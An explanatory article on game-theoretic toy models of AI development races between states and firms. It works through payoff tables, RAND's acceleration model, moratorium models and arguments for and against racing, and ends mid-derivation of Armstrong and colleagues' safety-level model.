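# Toy models of how governments and firms behave in AI development

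## What a toy model of AI competition contains

A toy model is a deliberately simplified model that keeps a few features of a situation to show how they interact. In toy models of AI development, two or more states or companies compete to build very capable AI. Each would gain from getting there first, but rushing makes a disaster more likely. The modeller gives each developer a few choices, scores every outcome for each developer, assumes that each wants the highest score it can get, and works out what they will do. Economists and scholars of international relations developed most of these methods decades ago while studying price wars, patents, navies and nuclear weapons. Researchers now use them to ask when developers would give up safety for speed, and when self-interest alone would stop them from doing so.

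"Toy" is a neutral term among scientists. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes toy models as strongly idealised models that represent a small number of causes and refer to a real phenomenon. Idealising can mean leaving something out, such as the colour of a pendulum, or distorting it, such as by assuming that people are perfectly rational. Models of AI races usually do both, leaving out elections and personalities and treating a whole country as a single decision-maker with one set of goals.

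A well-known toy model is the economist Thomas Schelling's account of segregated cities. Agents of two colours start out scattered at random on a grid, and an agent moves to a nearby empty spot whenever fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a few steps the agents have sorted themselves into blocks of one colour, although they would have preferred a mixed city. Modellers of AI races often look for a similar result, in which all the players help to produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

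### Players, moves and payoffs

Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, lists the essential elements of a game as players, actions, payoffs and information. A player is a decision-maker who takes the reactions of others into account. A modeller who wants to keep things simple treats customers who just buy less when a price rises as part of the environment, not as players. Game theorists call chance "Nature", and it moves at fixed points with fixed probabilities. In AI models, it typically determines whether the winner's system causes a disaster.

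A toy model can give its players very few actions. In the RAND research organisation's report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose only between a baseline and an accelerated pace. (Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most tasks people can do.) In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, each of the two firms can pick any speed between zero and one at every date.

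A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Rasmusen warns that finding the payoffs is often the hardest part of modelling a real situation. When chance affects the outcome, the modeller uses expected payoffs, which are averages over the possible outcomes.

A player's information is what it knows when it chooses, including what others have already done. The order of moves matters because it affects what each player knows. In Rasmusen's example, from a 1943 battle, an American general had to guess which route a Japanese convoy would take. If he had cracked the Japanese code, the right model would have him move second, even if both commanders acted in the same hour. A state with good spies inside a rival's laboratory should also be modeled as moving second.

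A strategy is a complete plan that covers even situations the player never expects to reach. In 1936 France's strategy was not to fight, and Germany remilitarised the Rhineland. Rasmusen argues that if France had planned to fight only if Germany moved in, Germany would have stayed out and France still would not have fought. France's action is the same under both strategies. Any model with threats depends on this distinction between strategy and action.

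The last part is a rule for predicting play, and an example from Rasmusen shows why a modeller needs one. A newcomer is thinking of opening a dry cleaner's in a town that already has one. The newcomer can expect to make $82,000 if the established shop keeps its prices high, and to lose $118,000 if it starts a price war. If the two responses are equally likely, entering loses $18,000 on average, so the newcomer should stay out. But once the newcomer is in, the established shop earns $82,000 by keeping prices high and loses $68,000 in a price war. It will therefore keep prices high, and the newcomer should enter. The advice changes because the newcomer now assumes that the established shop will also choose whatever earns it more.

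### Dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium

Suppose two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below come from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, with "cooperate" relabeled as "hold back" and "defect" as "race". The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
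|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A races | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the table, if B holds back, A gets −1 by holding back too and 0 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, the choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both race and get −2 each, although each would have got −1 if both had held back.

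Few games have a dominant strategy for every player, so modellers mostly rely on a weaker idea, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. When both states race, a state that stops on its own drops from −2 to −3, so that cell is an equilibrium. When both hold back, either can rise from −1 to 0 by racing, so that cell is not. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this one both states do worse than if both held back.

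### Three games from four payoffs

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two suspects who each do better by blaming the other, and so both serve longer than if neither had. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing and S for holding back alone.

Clifton separates two motives for racing. Greed is T − R, the gain from racing against a rival who holds back. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by racing against a rival who races. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive. Now exchange the top two payoffs, so that R > T > P > S:

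| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the coordination game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Greed no longer gives a state a reason to race, since it gets 2 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. An AI race could have these payoffs if a state that races alone is likely to suffer from its own disaster. A state may still race out of fear, because if the other races, it does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria. Both states prefer restraint, but which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than one half.

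The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how the hunt can fail even though everyone wants the stag. A hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the plan or will lose control at the sight of a rabbit. If he says so, the others begin to doubt him too, and each doubt makes running off more sensible.

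Go back to the prisoner's dilemma and exchange the bottom two payoffs instead, so that T > R > S > P:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. It has greed without fear, because holding back is the better choice against a rival who will certainly race. There are three equilibria. In two of them, one state races and the other holds back, and each state would prefer to be the one that races. In the third, both choose at random. With these payoffs each races one time in ten, so both race, the equivalent of a crash, one time in a hundred. A player can gain by visibly committing first, as a driver would by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

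Each of the three games fits a different part of AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Only the match between capability races and the prisoner's dilemma is disputed.

### What economics and international relations supply

Toy models of AI competition borrow the idea of an innovation race from economics, in which firms spend to reach a discovery first because the winner takes most of the reward. They also borrow the idea of an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on someone other than the decision-maker. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pushes the frontier into dangerous territory therefore risks its rival's profits as well as its own, but it takes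 only its own into account.

The most important idea these models borrow from international relations is the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as a situation where many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. This can happen even when no state wants conquest. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. The Germans saw that their colonies and trade were already vulnerable to it, but when they built a strong fleet of their own before the First World War, Britain saw that fleet as a threat.

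The severity of the dilemma depends above all on how much a state would suffer if a rival caught it unprepared. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions, because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself. For AI, then, much depends on whether a state that falls behind could recover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) places every great power in Austria's position, arguing that none would accept a rival with vastly more powerful AI.

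Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response. According to Schelling's Nobel citation, reproduced by Indiana University, the ability to retaliate can be more useful than the ability to resist, and uncertain retaliation is more credible than certain retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies deterrence to AI: states would disable a threatening AI project before it succeeded, and the prospect of this would discourage anyone from starting one. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely or less destructive. It raises the practical problem of checking that the other side complies.

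### What modellers use them for

One use of a toy model is to check whether an argument follows from its premises. The case for an American rush to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all tasks, assumes that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) grants that assumption and concludes that it would make the race itself extremely dangerous. One plausible reason is that the advantage that makes winning so attractive also gives the loser a strong reason to stop the winner. A surprising result like this is useful even when it looks wrong because, as Rasmusen says of the prisoner's dilemma, either the model or the original thought is mistaken, and it is worth finding out which.

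Models also show which quantities a conclusion depends on. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026, examines the common claim that states cannot stop because a rival would carry on. In its model, two states that could both abstain are in a prisoner's dilemma only while the chance of losing control of the AI is below a threshold, and in a stag hunt above it. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which is the worry people usually cite when they say that stopping is impossible.

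Abraham and colleagues built their model to let policymakers compare strategies. For example, a scheme that lets each country see what the other is doing may be enough in a coordination game, because each side wants to hold back once it is sure the other will. The same scheme achieves nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since a country that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing. A policy would have to change the payoffs, such as by adding penalties, or make the countries face the choice repeatedly so that each can punish the other later.

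A toy model yields a conditional statement, for example that players with certain payoffs and information would both race. It doesn't establish whether real governments have those payoffs. This differs from a forecast, which gives an event a probability or a date and can later be scored for accuracy. Reutlinger and colleagues note that most toy models are unsuited to precise quantitative prediction, and they report the sceptic's suspicion that such models are no more than "mathematized science fiction".

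Toy models are also easier to follow than detailed simulations. A climate model represents many causes and needs a computer to solve it, so no single scientist can follow it from start to finish. When a toy model is a two-by-two table, anyone can change one number and see what happens.

Role-playing exercises contain even more detail. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants faced an invented national-security crisis over AGI, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. Such exercises include the judgement and confusion that toy models leave out, but it is much harder to tell which assumption produced the outcome. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, groups models and wargames as sources of indirect lessons, separate from research that tries to measure the facts of AI development.

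### From Schelling to 2026

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960 during the nuclear arms race, treated game theory as a common framework for the social sciences. Over the next decades, political scientists including Jervis applied small games such as the prisoner's dilemma to crises and arms races. Schelling and the mathematician Robert Aumann won the 2005 Nobel prize in economics for their work on conflict and cooperation.

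Formal modelling of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which described teams that get ahead by skimping on safety. Over the following decade, a small literature added rewards and sanctions between developers, the price of computing power, and what each party knows about the others.

The number of models rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, and modellers began to replace the simplest parts of earlier models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on the financial theory of options. In its model, AI capability follows a random path that trends upwards, safety improves with research time at a diminishing rate, and each developer decides when to deploy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives one of two countries a head start and gives both the option of a moratorium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial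 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets the risks accumulate, which can create conditions for cooperation.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in charge of rival companies in a race of at least five rounds. An unsafe move gains 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a safe move, but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The same month, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examined when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

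## Two states choosing whether to accelerate

Whether rival states can stop racing depends on their payoffs. Abraham and colleagues built a model to test this with four numbers for pairs of countries such as the United States and China. The two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, which is smaller but still worth having because the loser can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

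The fourth number, c, is the harm from a disaster, such as loss of control, new weapons in the hands of amateurs, or a crisis between great powers that ends in war. It makes sense to read c as expected harm, the extra chance of disaster that acceleration brings multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. Much of what follows depends on the assumption that both countries suffer c if either accelerates, even when the careful one wins.

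### The dividing line

A country's expected payoff depends on its own pace and its rival's:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B. Accelerating also brings the cost c, which nobody would otherwise pay. So it pays to accelerate against a restrained rival only if

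(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the game changes when c crosses that value.

| Payoff to a country when | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| it accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| it holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, a country gets 6.6 by accelerating alone and 6 if both hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both accelerate, each still has an even chance of winning but has lost 1. With c = 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 4.6 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is now an equilibrium and the game is a coordination game.

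Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns. Against an accelerating rival, a country gets 5 instead of 3.4 by accelerating too when c = 1, and 3 instead of 1.4 when c = 3. The difference is 1.6 in both cases because, once the rival has accelerated, the country loses c whatever it does, and its choice affects only its chance of winning. A worse disaster therefore removes the temptation to race against a rival who holds back (greed), but doesn't change the incentive to match a rival who accelerates (fear).

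The worse the disaster would be, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it should do the same when q is greater than 1.6/c. It needs to be about 53 per cent confident when c = 3, but only 10 per cent confident when c = 16. As c falls towards 1.6, the confidence required rises towards 100 per cent, and when c is below 1.6 no amount of trust is enough.

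Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries create no more risk than one, and they list this among the assumptions that later work could relax. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in their model partly because of this assumption. Suppose instead that the expected loss is 1 if one country accelerates and 3 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 3.4 by holding back and 3 by accelerating, which makes this a game of chicken.

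### Choosing again until AGI arrives

Governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and play ends.

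Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Its total payoff is the one-shot payoff plus p/(1 − p) times the interim return, because p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI. With p = 0.9 there are nine. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Interim returns can support restraint or undermine it. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, restraint survives only if a country earns at least 0.07 more per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. With c = 3, restraint was already an equilibrium in the one-shot game, but it breaks down if a country earns over about 0.16 more per round by accelerating alone than when both hold back. A country could give up safe development for the products it expects to sell along the way.

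Now let each country respond to what the other has done. Under a "grim trigger" strategy both hold back, but if either ever accelerates, both accelerate for good. A country that is thinking of cheating compares a one-round head start with everything that comes after. Restraint holds if

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If the interim returns are zero, this becomes c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c = 1, it is 1 > 1.6(1 − p), so restraint holds whenever p is above 0.375. The same payoffs produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round, but it sets off a permanent race and so loses c whenever AGI arrives.

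A round in this model lasts as long as it takes one country to notice that the other has accelerated and to respond. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived is 41 per cent after four years and 33 per cent after five. Restraint would therefore survive a four-year delay in detection but not a five-year one. The closer AGI seems, the faster detection has to be. If the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries knew exactly which round would be the last, restraint would fail altogether. Neither would hold back in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

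Abraham and colleagues conclude that long-term cooperation is stable when p is high enough, provided that C is greater than D. That condition may not hold, because faster development could well bring useful products sooner, so that both countries earn more per round by racing. If C is 1, D is 1.2 and p is 0.9, each country gains an extra 0.2 per round from mutual racing, or 1.8 over nine rounds, which is more than the disaster cost of 1. A permanent race is then no punishment, and a longer wait for AGI makes restraint harder to sustain. The interim returns are free parameters in the model, and nobody has yet measured them.

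### When one state would pause alone

In the RAND model, a state never gains by holding back against a rival that is sure to accelerate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, reaches a different result by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. A leader and a laggard compete for superintelligence, and each can race or pause. The risk of disaster is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

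Four quantities determine the outcome. The capability gap is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from lost control, written here as L, is how bad a disaster is compared with a safe win, which has a value of 1. L can be greater than 1, since extinction could be far worse than victory is good. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the faster state wins.

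If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equivalent to closing 0.15 of the gap. A state then pauses whenever L is above a threshold, and there is one threshold for when the rival is pausing and a higher one for when the rival is racing. For a state whose rival has probability Q of winning at equal pace, they are

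- rival pausing: L ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))Q − 1
- rival racing: L ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)Q − 1.

Comparing the thresholds of the two states gives four "worlds". In Preemption both states race. In Trust each will pause if the other does, but will race otherwise. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these boundaries for a pair of equal rivals and for a leader with a large head start:

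| World | L, for equal rivals | L, when the leader has an 88% chance at equal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

If the leader in the right-hand column races against a laggard that also races, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent, but the chance of disaster falls to about 6 per cent, because only a victory by the laggard is then dangerous. When L is 2, the leader does better by pausing. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing.

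The same change has the same effect in the RAND model. Suppose the countries lose c only when an accelerating country wins. With A, B and x as before, a country that holds back alone gets 4.4 − 0.7c, and one that joins the race gets 6 − c. Holding back is better once c exceeds 5.3. A country that holds back now keeps a 30 per cent chance that AGI arrives safely, and if the disaster is large enough, that is worth more than improving its odds of winning.

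Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the kind of disaster. The winner's care is what matters if the danger is that the first superintelligence escapes its makers, but a reckless loser can also cause a war or hastily release a system that anybody could use to build a weapon. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also ends its model when one state succeeds, though it notes that a loser might go on to build its own system. A careless loser would then bring back the risk that the leader had paused to avoid.

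In the model, a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but slowly and with no risk, while a state that accelerates takes a 15 per cent risk. A pausing state can therefore still win, and when both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence. An actual moratorium would deny both states the prize for as long as it lasted, and slow development would not be perfectly safe, so the pause looks better in the model than it would be in practice. The two states' chances of winning also always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence, even though the paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether it is possible. Raising σ makes a lead in speed count for less. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the Trust threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to 0.8, and the Safe Harmony threshold from 8.9 to 2.2.

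### The 15 per cent and the rising sense of risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

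Fifteen per cent is a reasonable number to try, but it isn't a measurement. It is not one of these figures and can't be calculated from them. The share of researchers who see at least a 10 per cent chance is not a probability of the outcome, and the 31 per cent includes outcomes that are merely bad. The researchers estimated the overall danger from advanced AI, whereas the model's figure should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which is smaller if careful development also carries some risk.

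The number also does two jobs at once. It is the risk that a racing state accepts and the amount of speed that it gains, because the model converts lost safety into speed one for one. Raising it therefore has opposite effects on the two thresholds. For equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Risk accepted by racing | States can sustain a mutual pause if L is above | A state pauses against a racing rival if L is above |
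|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Suppose instead that a racing state gains as much speed as it did at 15 per cent risk, but the risk is only 5 per cent. A disaster would then have to be 6.8 times as bad as a safe win is good before the states could sustain a mutual pause. A sceptic of AI risk and a believer could agree on every formula in this model and still disagree about the moratorium, because they would put very different numbers into it.

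States act on their estimate of L, which the paper argues is rising. Its evidence includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed two months later. In a YouGov poll that year, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. President Biden then signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

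This is good evidence that concern rose in 2023 and early 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2026. Each poll was taken only once, so it cannot show a trend, and it surveyed the public, not the officials who would decide on a moratorium. American policy has since leaned the other way, with a national AI plan of July 2025 titled *Winning the Race*. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

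In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This is the best recent evidence on the other side, because governments seldom set up a channel for incidents they think will never happen. But a state can take a risk seriously and still decide to run it, so the agreement doesn't show whether either government's estimate of L has crossed a threshold. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay based on the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts this and interprets current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

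### The case for racing

Advocates of a US race to AGI have mostly argued in essays and policy papers, without formal models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before trying to refute it. That case starts from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a state that alone controls it can dominate others; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that power; and some rival is already racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the view most forcefully in a 2024 essay, writing that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

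A state that slows down alone therefore worsens its own position without making the world safe. In the RAND model with c = 1, a country that drops out of a mutual race cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent and still bears the full disaster cost. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute warned that a ban would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and give China "an enormous advantage". He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

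Three further arguments strengthen the case. The first is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes unbeatable, leaving the slower country with almost no chance. Setting x = 0 in the RAND model moves the dividing line from 1.6 to 4, so a disaster cost of 3 produces a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination game. The second is that safety researchers need powerful systems, both to study and to use as researchers. Slowing the frontier would then slow safety work too, so holding back would prevent less harm than it seems, which means a smaller c. The third is that AGI could cure diseases and make everybody richer, and every year of delay postpones those benefits. The RAND model leaves this out because AGI arrives on the same terms at either pace in the model.

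A state that fears disaster could still conclude that it should race. *The Manhattan Trap*, which opposes racing, gives an example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building is therefore the smaller risk. This conclusion depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If China's system would also carry a 10 per cent risk of lost control, the United States should refrain once it thinks Chinese dominance would be less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control.

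*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues formally that the RAND model describes the moment before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to enter. Once the race is under way, the paper argues, the rival's acceleration is a given, and the shared harm from a disaster cancels out of the decision. This amounts to removing the column of the RAND table where the rival holds back. If that column really should be removed, the earlier points about greed, trust and dividing lines no longer apply.

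However, the case for racing is an argument against slowing down a great deal, and people often use it against much smaller precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety tests under discussion might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a leading model. Staff at AI companies told its author that most of the cost would instead come from things like complexity and personnel. Even so, a precaution this cheap would leave x very close to one half, and the fear of falling behind would almost disappear.

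### The case that restraint is in each state's interest

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the main premise for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack the project to stop it. The paper considers three ways the racing state could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but the data centres are too big to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither state has time to spare for safety.

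The same premise makes losing control both worse and more likely. A machine that can defeat any military would be especially dangerous to lose control of. A state would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up. But sudden improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. According to the paper, whoever controlled the machine could also overpower their fellow citizens. This danger is real, but it may not deter leaders who expect to be in control.

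In the example in *The Manhattan Trap*, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore argues that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is low because they make mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone.

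We can use the RAND formula to check the argument without choosing payoffs. Since x cannot be less than zero, the gain from accelerating alone can never be more than half of A − B, the winner's advantage. So if the expected harm from disaster is more than half that advantage, the game cannot be a prisoner's dilemma, however decisive a head start may be. If accelerating adds a 15 per cent risk of disaster, the harm has to be at least 3.3 times the winner's advantage to meet this condition. That is easily met for somebody who thinks that human extinction is much worse than defeat, but not for somebody who thinks that defeat would be nearly as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* is right that a more powerful technology increases both the harm from disaster and the winner's advantage, but that doesn't show which increases faster.

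Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in three steps. In the initial game, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, though they warn that only the order of these numbers matters. First, they lower the payoff of mutual racing to 1 because racing increases many separate risks, from war to a gradual transfer of power to machines. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Second, they lower the payoff of racing alone to 3, equal to that of mutual restraint, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Third, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation is feasible and has benefits of its own, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

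Their long list of dangers therefore supports their argument less than one would expect. Lowering the payoff of mutual racing leaves a prisoner's dilemma unchanged as long as holding back alone is worse still. The game changes when a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and the decisive step there is assuming that cooperation works well, which advocates of racing deny. They could have made a stronger case from their own material. If racing is dangerous, it is also dangerous for a state that races alone, and in the RAND model this is enough to produce the coordination game when c is high.

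They have a better answer to the claim that safety research needs faster progress. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. Some of the work is political, such as persuading the loser of a race not to start a war, and better AI would not speed that up much. These points make it hard to believe that c is small just because safety research benefits from better models.

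They take no position on the hardest question, which is whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. The two camps disagree less here than they seem to. In the RAND model such a state should race, and in *The Manhattan Trap* it would do so in a trust dilemma. Only a model like that of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which a careful winner prevents the disaster, gives a reason to pause anyway. In practice, the camps disagree about whether the rival's choice is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't, because a state that races convinces its rival that it must race as well. An article on the legal site Lawfare makes the related point that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

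In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and companies were giving many leading models away. They cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support, in public statements or visible spending, for the belief that China was racing to AGI. Alibaba's later announcement and Ferguson's later description of the two races suggest otherwise. But Alibaba is one company, and a country can compete hard in AI without betting on reaching superintelligence first. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open. Advocates of this slowdown are betting that China would hold back if the United States did, while Pethokoukis is betting that it would not. Neither can cite a case in which the United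 States held back and China had to decide whether to do the same.

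## How much safety a racing developer gives up

In the models so far, a state can only race or hold back. Developers also make many smaller choices, such as how long to test a system before releasing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Two models let developers choose any level of safety from none to complete, and show how far competition lowers it. Their results differ on whether a race is safer when the rivals know each other's capabilities.

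### Capability minus safety

Armstrong and colleagues wrote the older model in 2013 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2016. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. (In the RAND model, c was the harm from a disaster.) Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team deploys an AI.

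Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. If µ is 10, teams' capabilities typically differ by several points, so precautions rarely change the result. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any team that keeps all of its own.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0.4, a rival's safe win is 40 per cent as bad for the team as a disaster.

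Enmity in this sense also depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses W for the winner's advantage and L for the harm from losing control. Rescaling its payoffs to run from 0 to 1 gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + L). If a disaster is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, e is at most 0.1, even when the loser of a safe race gets nothing. Developers who fear extinction much more than defeat therefore have low enmity, even if they are bitter rivals.

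In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for one safety level s that none of them wants to leave. To find it, we work out whether a team would benefit from cutting its safety by a small amount ε while the others stay at s.

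- Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/µ.
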